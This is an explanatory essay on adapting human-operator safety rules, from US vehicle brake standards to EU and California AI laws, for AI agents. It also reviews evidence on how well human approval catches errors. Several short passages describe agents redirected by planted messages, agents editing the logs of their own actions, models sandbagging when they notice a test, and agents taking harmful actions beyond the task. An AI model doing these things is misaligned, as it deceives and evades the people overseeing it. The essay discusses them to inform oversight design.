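# Writing safety standards for AI agents when existing rules assume a human operator

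## How safety rules came to assume a human operator

Many safety rules require a person, the human operator, to run, watch or approve what a system does. For example, a rule may require that a driver be able to press a brake or that a manager approve a payment. When a machine takes over the work, such a rule may block a safe design, or it may stay in force while the person's part becomes a formality. US vehicle regulators have faced this problem since about 2015, when Google asked them how it could certify a car with no steering wheel or pedals, and they have worked on it largely in public. People now face a version of this problem when writing rules for AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps by taking actions such as running code, sending messages or making payments.

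The US brake standard for cars and light trucks requires a control designed for a human driver, however well the car stops. Under *Standard No. 135; Light vehicle brake systems* (eCFR), the service brakes "shall be activated by means of a foot control". Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seat electric car, has no steering wheel or foot pedals, according to the trade outlet TTNews. Adding a pedal only to satisfy the rule could make the car less safe. Crowell's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's client alert, points out that a passenger might press it, by accident or on purpose, and interfere with the system that is driving.

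In June 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which is responsible for the standard, proposed dropping the pedal requirement for vehicles that no human will ever drive while keeping the existing limits on stopping distance (NHTSA, *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*). After a request for more time, NHTSA (2026) extended the comment period to August 26. The old wording still applies to manufacturers until a final rule takes effect, according to another law firm's summary, Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

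### How the federal standards work

Standard No. 135 is one of the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), the numbered US rules that every new vehicle must meet before sale. There were more than 60 in 2018. Some provisions are design requirements, which specify equipment a vehicle must have, as the foot-control rule does. Others are performance requirements, which set a result, such as a maximum stopping distance, without specifying how to achieve it. A standard usually also contains a test procedure, the steps NHTSA follows to check that a vehicle complies.

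In the US, manufacturers certify their own cars, and no official approves a model before it goes on sale. NHTSA's *Removing Regulatory Barriers for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems* (2019), a request for public comment on how to test cars without controls, describes the certificate as the manufacturer's declaration, made with reasonable care, that the vehicle meets each standard and would pass if tested by the published procedure. The manufacturer does not have to run that procedure itself. NHTSA later buys and tests some vehicles, and a failure can lead to a recall.

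The test procedure matters a good deal under this arrangement, because a manufacturer that knows exactly how NHTSA will test a car can design it accordingly and certify it with some confidence. If the procedure calls for a part that the car lacks, the manufacturer cannot predict how NHTSA will test the car, and NHTSA cannot test it.

Federal law also sets three criteria for every standard:

- It must be practicable, both technologically and economically.
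- It must be objective. Identical tests in identical conditions must produce identical results, and scientific measurement, not opinion, must decide whether a vehicle complies.
- It must meet the need for safety.

The criteria also apply when NHTSA amends a standard. If the agency removed the brake pedal from a test, for instance, it would need another measurable way to command the brakes. It could not have an engineer judge whether the car slowed down well enough.

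The need for objective tests is probably also one reason the rules assumed a driver in the first place. Rule-writers who want a repeatable test look for something they can measure, such as the force on a pedal or the angle of a steering wheel. For decades, every car had pedals and a steering wheel in front of a human driver. Even the stopping distance in Standard No. 135, which seems to measure only results, starts when force is applied to the brake control.

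### The driver in the left front seat

NHTSA listed the assumptions behind its standards in a 2018 request for comment, *Removing Regulatory Barriers for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems*. The standards assume a human driver who sits in the left front seat and needs to reach certain controls and see certain displays. More basically, they assume that every vehicle has at least one person in it, which would not be true of a delivery vehicle with no cabin. The regulations even define the driver as the occupant "seated immediately behind the steering control system", so nobody in a car without a steering wheel fits the definition.

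NHTSA developed almost all of the standards well before automated driving was practical, and there is little sign that anyone chose a human driver over some alternative. In a January 2026 notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of rules and notices, the agency traced many of the standards to the hardware and test inputs of the 1970s and 1980s. It had revised its rules for new technology before, when digital dashboards replaced analog ones and when electric cars arrived, but those revisions dealt with the car's equipment and still assumed a human driver.

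Even so, the FMVSS do not prohibit automated driving systems (ADS), as NHTSA wrote in 2018 and again in 2019. An ADS is hardware and software that can do the whole task of driving on a sustained basis, at least under stated conditions. It does not complicate testing or certification as long as the car keeps conventional seating and its manual driving controls, meaning the steering wheel, pedals and other devices a person uses to drive. A company can therefore fit an ADS to an ordinary car and certify the car like any other. Testing and certification become complicated when the company removes the wheel and pedals or turns the seats around.

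The standards contain no provisions on how well an ADS drives. A car with a mediocre ADS can therefore comply with Standard No. 135 if it has a brake pedal, even an unused one, but without the pedal it could not comply however good its ADS was. NHTSA can still investigate a mediocre ADS as a defect under a separate power, which it uses once it has reason to suspect a problem.

### One authority for the vehicle, another for the driver

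The federal standards covered the vehicle and could leave out driving skill because states licensed drivers, registered cars and policed the roads. Safe driving needs both a machine that responds properly and someone who knows when to use it, and this division of responsibility covered both reasonably well for most of the twentieth century.

Braking shows how responsibility was divided between federal vehicle standards and state driver examiners. The federal test measures how far a car travels after somebody applies the brake. It does not measure whether that person would have seen the pedestrian. NHTSA acknowledged in 2019 that the value of a foot brake rests on an expectation that "a human driver will reliably use the service brakes" to avoid obstacles. That expectation was reasonable, and state examiners checked it, at least in a basic way, so it never had to appear in a federal standard,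 and Standard No. 135 does not include it.

In a car with an ADS, the system that decides when to brake is part of the vehicle. States have no driving test designed for it, and the brake standard covers only what happens after the decision. According to Sidley, NHTSA acknowledged that its 2026 proposal does not address whether the brakes are "actuated appropriately given a specific driving scenario". NHTSA says it is separately developing performance requirements for real-world driving and will use its power over defects in the meantime. States keep considerable authority over how automated vehicles operate, and some restrict them heavily.

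This gap underlies a dispute that has continued since the first consultation. In 2018, some safety advocates told NHTSA that it should write standards for the ADS before removing any barriers. Manufacturers and technology companies wanted NHTSA to address the barriers soon, through exemptions and reinterpretations of the existing text as well as slower rulemaking. NHTSA took up the narrower question of how to amend the existing standards. The advocates were right that rewriting only the vehicle rules leaves the driver's tasks without a standard. But the gap exists whenever software does the driving, whether or not the vehicle has a pedal, so keeping the pedal requirement does not close it.

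State officials still want a person they can license. In its comment on the brake proposal, AAMVA (2026), the association of the officials who license drivers and register vehicles in the United States and Canada, said that anyone who operates an automated vehicle remotely must hold suitable driving credentials. This requirement is sensible for remote operators, but it does not address the decisions that the ADS makes by itself.

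### Approving and supervising AI agents

Rules for AI agents seldom mention a pedal or a seat, but they may similarly place a person at a fixed point in the work. People often confuse two common kinds of control.

Human approval, which engineers often call having a "human in the loop", is a control that prevents an action from going ahead until a person agrees to it. Human supervision, or a "human on the loop", is a control under which the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. Suppose an agent pays a company's suppliers. Under human approval, each payment waits until a clerk agrees to it. Under human supervision, the agent makes the payments while the clerk follows them on a screen and can halt them. If the clerk is away, payments stop under approval but continue under supervision.

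Agents have taken over more work in programming than in any other field for which there are figures. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*, AI generates three-quarters of Google's new code, up from a quarter in October 2024. Human developers then review the code, which is a form of approval. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company was moving towards workflows in which AI systems act more autonomously. This suggests that people will supervise more and approve less, though he did not put it in those terms.

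Google DeepMind gave more detailed figures in October 2026, which appear in Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), a Chinese article on whether AI can now improve itself. By September, AI was making 91.3% of the laboratory's code changes. But only 11.9% of merge requests (proposals to add a batch of changes to the shared code) counted as fully autonomous, meaning they took fewer than three rounds of human instruction. In the other 88.1%, people set the direction, corrected the work over several rounds or rewrote core parts by hand.

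At one of the leading laboratories, in a field where agents are strong, people still steered or contributed to about 88% of the changes. This is evidence against treating the human operator as already obsolete, but it is weaker evidence for mandatory approval. The figure measures how often people guided the work, not how often they decided whether to accept the result or how many errors they caught. A person may have approved all of the autonomous changes or none of them.

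The volume of code matters too. The Decoder reports that developers at Anthropic, another leading AI company, produced on average eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before coding agents. Anthropic said this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity, since lines of code are an imperfect measure. But the number of lines does roughly measure how much a reviewer has to read. If a team had to approve eight times as much code in the same hours, each line would get an eighth of the attention, even though a rule requiring approval would be as strict on paper as before.

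### Where agents differ from cars

The history of vehicle regulation is useful because regulators had to work through the whole problem, from old wording to new tests, although vehicles do a narrower range of tasks than AI agents.

Roads vary enormously, but a car's task is always driving, and a developer can state operating limits, the conditions under which the system is designed to work, such as particular streets, speeds or weather. An agent's tasks are open-ended. The same agent may repair a program and then answer customers' complaints, and a user can give it a job its developer never considered. NHTSA could ask what a brake pedal was for and expect one fairly short answer, but the purpose of an approval step over an agent may change with the task, from preventing fraud to catching a typing error.

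Agents also change often, so test results may describe a model that users have already replaced. Google launched four Gemini 4 models in the autumn of 2026, and The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said a major reason for the laboratory's progress was that AI helps to build its own successors. Cars receive software updates as well, but the brakes that NHTSA tests stay much the same from year to year.

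AI agents can also be copied quickly. A robotaxi company has to build each car before adding it to the fleet, but a software company can start thousands of copies of an agent in minutes, and any flaw in one is in all of them. An agent that made one serious mistake in 10,000 actions might seem reliable to anyone who watched it for a day. If its copies took a million actions a day between them, they would make about a hundred such mistakes daily, and a person approving actions one at a time would have little chance of keeping up.

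The brake test takes place on a dry, nearly level surface at between 0 and 40°C, and no one is trying to make the brakes fail. AI agents read messages and web pages, and an attacker can write one to redirect them. A high pass rate on ordinary cases is therefore less reassuring for an agent than for a brake, because the attacker looks for the cases in which the agent fails.

An agent with permission to edit a company's code may even be able to edit the code that records what it does. It may also behave differently when tested. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on evaluation awareness (whether a model notices that it is being tested) and deliberate underperformance. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised an emissions test and reduced emissions while it lasted. But Volkswagen's engineers had to write that software, while a model can learn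 such behaviour in training without anyone intending it. NHTSA's criterion of objectivity relies on identical conditions producing identical results, which is much harder to arrange when the system can tell that it is being tested.

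## Finding where a rule depends on a human

Before regulators can rewrite a rule that assumes a human operator, they have to find where it does so. The brake pedal is an easy case because the standard names it, but other rules depend on a person through a definition, a test or a deadline. NHTSA began looking for these dependencies in August 2015, about three months before Google's letter, when it engaged the Volpe Center, a research centre of the US Department of Transportation, to list the FMVSS that might hinder automated vehicles or unconventional cabins.

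### Searching the vehicle standards

Volpe published its report in March 2016. Its team had gone through the standards twice, looking for different things.

The team ran a "driver reference scan", a search for explicit and implicit references to a human driver, and found them in many standards.

But a reference to the driver's seat causes no trouble in a car that still has one, so the team also ran a concepts scan, which started from vehicles instead of words. The team made up 13 automated vehicles, from cars with limited automation to driverless designs with novel interiors, and checked which standards might be a problem for each.

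According to a summary NHTSA printed in 2018, the concepts scan flagged 32 of 63 standards, all of them potential problems for fully self-driving vehicles with no driver controls or with a novel design. Only two were potential problems for automated vehicles that kept a conventional layout: the brake standard, which refers to a foot control, and Standard No. 114, which covers theft protection and rollaway.

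No. 114 posed a small difficulty. The standard requires a car with an automatic transmission to stay in park unless the key is in the starting system, and Volpe asked whether a code sent from a smartphone app counted as a key. NHTSA had long accepted codes from wireless transponders as keys, and it noted that Volpe had given no reason to treat a phone differently.

The 32 items on Volpe's list are best read as places to look. Volpe deliberately flagged anything doubtful, including the flammability of interior materials and the release handle inside the trunk, which have little to do with who is driving. Some of the 32 may need no change, and others may need only a new definition.

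Translating the standards has taken years, much longer than the months spent on the inventory. In 2017 NHTSA commissioned the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute (VTTI) to work out possible new wording and tests, one standard at a time. In 2019 NHTSA expected the institute to finish 30 standards that year and the rest by mid-2021. NHTSA published the first volume of results, covering 12 standards, in 2020. The fourth volume, *FMVSS considerations for vehicles with automated driving systems* by Stowe, Kizyma and colleagues (2025), came out in December 2025, and the project's web page, VTTI's *FMVSS Considerations for Automated Driving Systems*, describes the work as ongoing.

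### Truck rules, which also govern conduct

The FMVSS cover equipment, but most oversight rules for AI cover what people do. A closer model is Volpe's second review, *Review of the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Regulations for Automated Commercial Vehicles* by Perlman, Bogard and colleagues (2018). The regulations it reviews apply to commercial trucks and buses that cross state lines. They cover the driver's training, licence, health, working hours and daily routine as well as the vehicle's equipment.

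Four reviewers read the whole text, then two of them went through each part in detail. They again used 13 concepts, ranging from a truck with driver assistance to an empty truck that somebody occasionally checks on remotely. For each concept, they asked whether the operator could comply and whether an inspector could verify it. They also flagged requirements that an operator could meet but that would add cost without improving safety, such as limits on working hours for a truck with no driver.

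The regulations do not appear to say anywhere that a truck must have a human driver, but they set requirements for drivers, some of which are impossible to meet without one. For instance, the driver must inspect the cargo within the first 50 miles and again every three hours or 150 miles, and a truck with nobody on board has no one to get out and do this.

The regulations define a driver as "any person who operates any commercial motor vehicle", and a "person" can be a corporation. This is much looser than the definition for cars, which refers to the occupant behind the steering control. Perlman and colleagues listed several candidates for the driver of an automated truck, including the ADS, the company that developed it, a technician on board and a remote supervisor.

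If the rules treat a technician who never drives as the driver, that technician must still show that they can reverse a truck in a straight line. If the rules treat the ADS as the driver, regulators have to decide what a drug test or a medical examination means for software. A new definition of "driver" would settle some of these questions, but cargo inspection would still be a problem for a truck with nobody on board.

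### Three kinds of dependence

In 2019 NHTSA went back to its crash-avoidance standards, which cover things like brakes, lights and tyres, and sorted most of the barriers into three types:

- **The standard requires a manual control.** The brake standard requires a foot control.
- **The test uses a manual control.** The standard for electronic stability control, which helps to keep a car from skidding, does not require a steering wheel. But NHTSA tests it with a machine that turns one.
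- **A term assumes a human.** The word "driver" becomes unclear when no person drives.

The sorting is useful because each type needs a different fix. When a standard requires a control, NHTSA has to decide whether the control is still necessary. If only the test uses the control, the requirement can stay, but NHTSA needs another way to run the test. An unclear term needs a definition. NHTSA left that problem to later documents because "driver" appears in all the standards.

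One provision can contain several of these barriers. In NHTSA's table of examples, the turn signal switch and the parking brake control on heavy vehicles with air brakes each count both as a required control and as a control used in the test. The table has no column for unclear terms, but the parking brake provision would belong in one, because it requires the control to be "operable by a person seated in the normal driving position". Anyone who removed the required control from that provision would still have to revise the test and decide what "normal driving position" means in a truck that has no such position.

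### The same sorting for AI rules

Three laws on automated decisions show how this works outside vehicles.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires that "natural persons" (human beings, as opposed to companies) can effectively oversee a high-risk AI system while it is in use. Many systems used in hiring, education and migration count as high-risk. Among other things, the people overseeing a system must be able to halt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on a match until "at least two natural persons" have separately verified and confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

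Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes this as a general ban with listed exceptions, such as contractual necessity or explicit consent. If a company relies on either exception, the person affected still has a right to "human intervention".

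California's SB 1120, a health insurance law passed in 2024, bars insurers from letting software deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A decision about medical necessity may be made "only by a licensed physician or a licensed health care professional" with the relevant competence.

NHTSA's test column needs some adaptation here. A vehicle test checks a product, usually once, but these laws may rely on a person to establish a fact in every case, such as whether two faces match.

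| Provision | Requires a human control or step | Uses a person to establish a fact | Contains a term that becomes unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14: stop function | Yes | No | No |
| AI Act, Article 14: two-person check | Yes | Yes: whether the match is correct | No |
| GDPR, Article 22: main right | No | No | Yes: "solely" |
| GDPR, Article 22: safeguard | Yes | No | Yes: "intervention" |
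| California SB 1120 | Yes | Yes: whether care is necessary | No |

The stop function is most like the brake pedal, but the rule is less specific about the means because it allows a "similar procedure". With a stop function, the person supervises and steps in if necessary. In the two-person check, people approve the match, and their role is harder to replace. Before software could take over the check, somebody would have to find another way to establish that a match was correct, much as NHTSA needs another way to steer the car in its stability test.

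The main right in Article 22 is unusual because it depends on a human, through the word "solely", without mentioning one. If a bank's software recommends refusing a loan and an employee clicks to confirm, whether the decision is still based solely on automated processing depends on what the employee did. The sentence that sets out the right gives no way to measure that.

The wording also limits what a regulator can do without new legislation. NHTSA told Google in 2016 that the agency could read "driver" in some standards to mean the automated system. A regulator would find it very hard to read "natural persons" that way.

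### Which version is in force

Both EU laws were under revision in 2025 and 2026, so an inventory has to record dates as well as wording.

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, including Article 14, were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The EU postponed them with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which was published on July 24 and entered into force on July 27, according to the law firm Cooley. A note by another law firm, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment and education, and August 2, 2028 for systems built into products that EU safety law already covers. The 2027 date applies to the two-person check because it concerns biometrics.

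In the legal commentary *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the changes are more cosmetic than real and mainly gave Brussels more time. But the delay is useful for anyone who wants to repair the human oversight rules, because they can change a requirement before companies have built their products and staffing around it.

The GDPR already applies, but in November 2025 the European Commission separately proposed loosening its Article 22 to make automated decisions easier. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, seemed reluctant. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, found that an early Council draft appeared to have removed the proposed changes to the structure of Article 22.

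The Council agreed its negotiating position on October 21, 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The European Parliament had yet to agree its own, and negotiations could not begin until it did, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The existing wording of Article 22 stays in force unless the Council and Parliament agree on a new one.

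### What a word search misses

A search for "human", "person", "operator" and "approve" would find most of the provisions in the table, but it would miss the main sentence of Article 22 and rules that depend on a person without mentioning one.

In 2018, NHTSA pointed out that some of its test procedures seem, as written, to suit a vehicle that no human can drive, yet it may be unclear how anyone would instruct the vehicle to carry them out. For example, the test for tyre pressure warnings involves driving the car along particular public roads. A human driver can easily follow that instruction, but an automated driving system (ADS) whose operating limits exclude those roads could not.

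The hidden dependence in AI rules is often on human speed. For example, the GDPR gives an organisation 72 hours, where feasible, to report a data breach to the authorities after becoming aware of it. That is a reasonable time for people to investigate what other people did. But an agent that takes one action a second takes about 259,000 actions in 72 hours, so a report filed on time may cover only a small part of what has happened by then. The deadline may still suit the authority's purposes, but it can no longer be the main way of limiting the damage.

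The California law has the opposite problem. When legislators passed it, the same section of the state's health code gave insurers five business days for most decisions on requests for care. If software prepares many more cases for the same physicians and the deadline stays the same, the physicians will have less time for each case, even if everyone follows the rule.

Record-keeping rules can preserve a human step after legislators have removed it elsewhere. For remote biometric identification, Article 12 of the AI Act requires the system's logs to identify the people who verified the results. If legislators dropped the two-person check from Article 14 but overlooked Article 12, companies would still have to record who verified the results, even though nobody was required to verify them. An inventory should therefore include both the provisions that a rule cites and the provisions that cite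 it.

Staffing rules may use a stand-in for a person, such as a user account. Many companies require one employee to enter a payment and another to approve it, and their software enforces this by checking that two different accounts were used. If agents hold both accounts, the software will accept the payment and the log will look normal. But two copies of the same agent may well share a flaw, and the company wanted two people because they were unlikely to make the same mistake or join in the same fraud.

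The hardest dependence to find is a limit that nobody wrote down. A rule about sending legal notices or placing orders may set no daily maximum because a clerk could manage only so many. When an agent takes over, that practical limit disappears even though the text is the same. The truck reviewers tried to catch such omissions, which a search of the text would miss, by asking whether the regulations assumed requirements without specifying them.

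A version of Volpe's concepts scan can, at least in part. Suppose a company uses an agent to screen job applicants. A reviewer could write down several arrangements and run each of them against the rules:

- The agent ranks the applicants and a recruiter decides.
- The agent rejects applicants unless a recruiter objects within a day.
- The agent rejects applicants and a recruiter looks at a sample each month.
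- The agent rejects applicants and a second agent checks its work.

If the recruiter actually makes the decision, the ranking arrangement is probably outside Article 22. The monthly sample is probably inside it, because no person took part in most of the rejections. The check by a second agent is probably inside it too. The one-day objection period is harder to classify, because the record is the same whether the recruiter read every file or was on holiday. All four arrangements could have a stop button, but in the monthly one the recruiter might press it weeks after the damage.

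As with cars, the arrangement closest to the old way of working meets the fewest barriers. A company can easily comply by keeping a recruiter's signature on every rejection, even if the recruiter reads nothing, just as a manufacturer can keep a brake pedal that nobody uses. Reviewers who check only whether companies can comply will miss this case. They would catch it if they also asked, as the truck reviewers did, which requirements add cost without improving safety, but to answer that they have to know what the recruiter's decision was supposed to achieve.

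## Working out what the human control was for and whether it works

NHTSA had to answer a similar question about the brake pedal in 2019. Standard No. 135 has a stated purpose, to ensure safe braking in normal and emergency conditions, but that does not explain why the control has to be under the driver's foot. So before it considered changing the requirement, NHTSA worked out what the pedal did for the driver, and found three interests behind it:

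- The driver can slow the car while keeping the best possible control of the steering.
- The driver always knows that a foot control works the brakes.
- A foot can press harder than a hand, which mattered in cars without power brakes.

Pressing hard on the brake matters much less now that the vast majority of new cars have power brakes. Steering while braking and knowing where to find the brake still matter to anyone who drives, but none of the three matters in a car that no human will ever drive. If NHTSA had gone straight to redrafting, it might have changed "foot control" to "foot control or equivalent device" and made manufacturers fit a brake button that nobody needed. It would also have had no basis for choosing among its options, which ranged from keeping the pedal in every vehicle to requiring a different control that a machine could operate.

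NHTSA also warned that equipment can acquire unplanned uses. It may have required outside mirrors so that drivers could see behind them, but people in parked cars also use them to check whether it is safe to get out. A year earlier, General Motors had asked for an exemption for a car without manual controls. The company sorted the requirements that assume a human driver into controls, information for the driver and protection for occupants, and argued that its car needed only the protection. Under that scheme, a mirror would probably count as information for the driver and could be removed, even though a passenger would still need it before opening a door into a cycle lane.

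### What a person's approval is for

Lawmakers who put a person into an automated process rarely say what they want that person to do, according to three law professors, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*. Unless they do, nobody can tell whether adding the person has worked. Crootof and colleagues list nine possible roles, and one person often fills several of them. For someone drafting a rule about AI agents, most of these come down to five purposes. Suppose a state unemployment office uses an agent to look for fraud, and an officer has to approve each accusation. The officer might be there for any of these reasons:

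- To catch errors, such as the agent confusing two people with the same name.
- To stop harm in time, for instance by halting the accusations when their number suddenly triples.
- To take responsibility, so that a named official answers for each accusation.
- To give the accused someone to appeal to, who will listen and can change the outcome.
- To keep a grave decision in human hands, so that the state punishes nobody unless a person has decided to.

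An officer may serve one of these purposes well and another badly. An officer who never meets claimants might catch nearly every error but give a claimant no chance to explain a missing payslip. An appeals officer might listen patiently to every claimant, but only months after the state has taken their wages. A rule that requires only "human approval" does not distinguish between these two officers.

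Lawmakers might be less keen to write down some of the nine roles. A person may be there to protect jobs, to slow the system down, or to serve as a "stand-in", whose presence shows that somebody has done something about the risks of automation. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop are currently stand-ins.

Approval steps can also have unplanned uses. An officer who reads fraud files every day keeps the skill to take over if the software fails, and may be the first to notice that the accusations look different after an update. Neither use will appear in the text of the rule, so a drafter would have to watch the officers at work or look through the cases they sent back to find them.

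### The case for a person when the software is more accurate

If the agent made fewer mistakes than any officer, there would be less reason to keep an officer to catch errors. But the claimant would still want someone to appeal to, and someone would still have to be accountable for the accusation.

In a speech on October 30, 2026, to a meeting organised by the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life, Pope Leo XIV said that people must never delegate certain decisions (Leo XIV, 2026, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita (30 ottobre 2026)*). He said that when officials enter someone on a list of suspects or in a border-control database, they risk reducing that person to a piece of data. He said people must always oversee decisions about someone's life or liberty, or about using force, and that their oversight has to be "effective, informed, and responsible"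 (English wording from Silverman, 2026, *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*). He also opposed legal personhood for AI systems because it could obscure human responsibility and leave people who suffer harm facing "a faceless entity".

The argument does not need a religious premise. When a state imprisons someone or refuses them asylum, it acts through officials. Other people can demand reasons from those officials, overrule them, or dismiss or prosecute them, and the officials can also refuse to act. A government that needs thousands of officers to carry out an unjust order has to persuade or frighten them, and replacing them with software removes that obstacle. Accuracy does not measure this protection, because software that carried out the unjust order perfectly would get a perfect score.

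There is also a legal case for having a person explain decisions. Courts and agencies owe people reasons partly so that they can contest them and give their own side. Software often cannot give a satisfactory explanation. A person can, but only if they understand how the software reached its recommendation. Crootof and colleagues say French administrative law requires this understanding. Without it, the person may just be making up a justification afterwards. Crootof and colleagues also cite a 2021 study in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved. That finding supports including a person, but it is also a reason for suspicion, because a person's signature might make a decision look more legitimate without improving it.

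Lobel (2024) takes the opposing view in *Automation Rights*, finding it puzzling that lawmakers want to require a human in the loop when there is significant evidence that automation works well in fields such as health care, transport and finance. Where she is right, requiring a human harms some people. If a tired official wrongly accuses a person whom the software would have cleared, that person has a serious complaint too. Anyone who wants to keep a human for reasons other than accuracy should therefore be willing to say how many extra errors they would accept.

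It also matters which decisions count as grave. An automated driving system that brakes for a pedestrian makes a decision that affects human life, and nobody could approve it in time. If the principle covered every such decision, it would rule out automatic braking. But in Leo's examples of suspect lists, border databases and autonomous weapons, an institution directs its power at a person. The principle is much easier to defend if it is limited to decisions like these. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, and Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, made a similar distinction in an August 2026 joint statement quoted by Silverman, which described "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines" as a moral red line.

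Leo's wording also requires more than a person's agreement. Someone who approves a detention without reading the file is not providing effective or informed oversight. So even people who fully accept his argument still need to know whether the human reviewer can provide that oversight.

### How well people catch errors

People who work with automated systems tend to rely on them too much, which is known as automation bias. They may follow a system's advice when it is wrong, or miss a problem because the system raised no alarm. This is awkward for rules that require a person to check an algorithm, since the person is supposed to be most useful in those cases.

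Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies of this kind in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some stress that officials may overrule it, and others require meaningful human involvement. Green found two flaws. First, the evidence, including research on automation bias, suggests that people cannot do the oversight the policies expect. Second, by making it look as though someone is in control, the policies help governments justify faulty algorithms and shift the blame for mistakes to front-line staff. He would rather institutions justify using an algorithm before they adopt it.

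Human review seems to prevent some errors. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS that worked much like the fraud agent described above, but without the officer. It flagged people for fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that often went unread, and charged people. If they did not respond, it began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found 93% of these accusations were wrong. Where a human reviewer took part, 44% were wrong.

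The reviewers probably helped a lot, but the cases they saw may have differed from the rest, so the gap between the two figures is not a reliable measure of their effect. Even with human review, 44 of every 100 accusations were wrong, which is a terrible result. After a class action, the state committed to involving a person in every fraud determination. If the reviewers did no better than before, many innocent people would still be accused.

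Crootof and colleagues blame this kind of outcome on what they call the "MABA-MABA trap", after the lists engineers once made of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers see that the software lacks judgment, so they add a person and expect to get the strengths of both. But automation changes the person's job. An officer who used to investigate claims now spends the day watching for the software's rare mistakes, and people are bad at staying alert for that.

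### What approval rates show

The largest recent figures on approval come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. For most of its history, it asked users for approval by default before running commands or modifying files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

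Most of the requests were probably sound, so that figure does not show that users are careless. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful. A reviewer who catches every harmful request will approve 99.9% of all requests, and one who clicks without reading will approve 100%. Their approval rates are almost identical, even though the second reviewer stops none of the harm.

A comparison with plan approvals is a little more informative. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so the same population does push back when asked about the direction of the work. But people can reject a plan simply because they would prefer a different approach, and there is less to disagree about in a command to list some files.

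To measure how many harmful requests people catch, researchers need to know which requests are harmful. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not what it was measuring. They blocked the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

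This result warrants caution. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real developer. Some of the fall over a session may also be a selection effect, if the people who got through 50 prompts tended to be the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic published the study in a post announcing that an automated check would replace most prompts by default, so it had a commercial interest in showing that manual approval works badly.

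Still, 13.6% is very low, and the testers in the study would have added little as a backup to the automated check. That check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, and the testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, or about 5%.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because a model graded the sessions and users were not randomly assigned to a mode.

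Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, got a much better result from people with no professional software background. In one part of the experiment, 34 people approved or denied each of 18 actions by a simulated assistant handling their email and a trip. The task required 11 of these actions. The other seven, which included reading private messages and buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond it. Participants blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task and approved 94.1% of the required ones.

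Thirty of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which was their most common lapse and a fairly harmless one. They approved about a third of the other six kinds of excess.

Yan's participants may have done so much better than Anthropic's testers because Yan described every action in plain language, the session was short, and seven of the 18 requests deserved a refusal. Anthropic's testers had to spot a single dangerous command in a run of ordinary ones. Harmful requests are presumably rare in real work too, so Anthropic's experiment is more realistic in this respect.

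Yan's results don't support asking people less often in the hope that they will look harder at each request. People who judged all 18 actions approved the seven that went too far 40% of the time. A second group of 44 people saw only the ten actions that a model had referred to them, including all seven excessive ones, and approved those seven 46% of the time. A third group of 35 people wrote their own rules in advance, saw about 11 requests each, and approved 67% of the excessive actions that reached them. The groups differed in other ways, and 18 actions may be too few to tire anyone, so fewer prompts might still help over a long working day, though nobody should assume that they will.

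People in all three groups said they felt highly in control. A survey showing that a company's users feel in control of their agents would therefore be very weak evidence of how much harm those users are stopping.

### How people change with experience

As users get used to an agent, many stop approving each action. Anthropic's study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people who had used it for about 750 sessions, it was over 40%, according to Blockchain News. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

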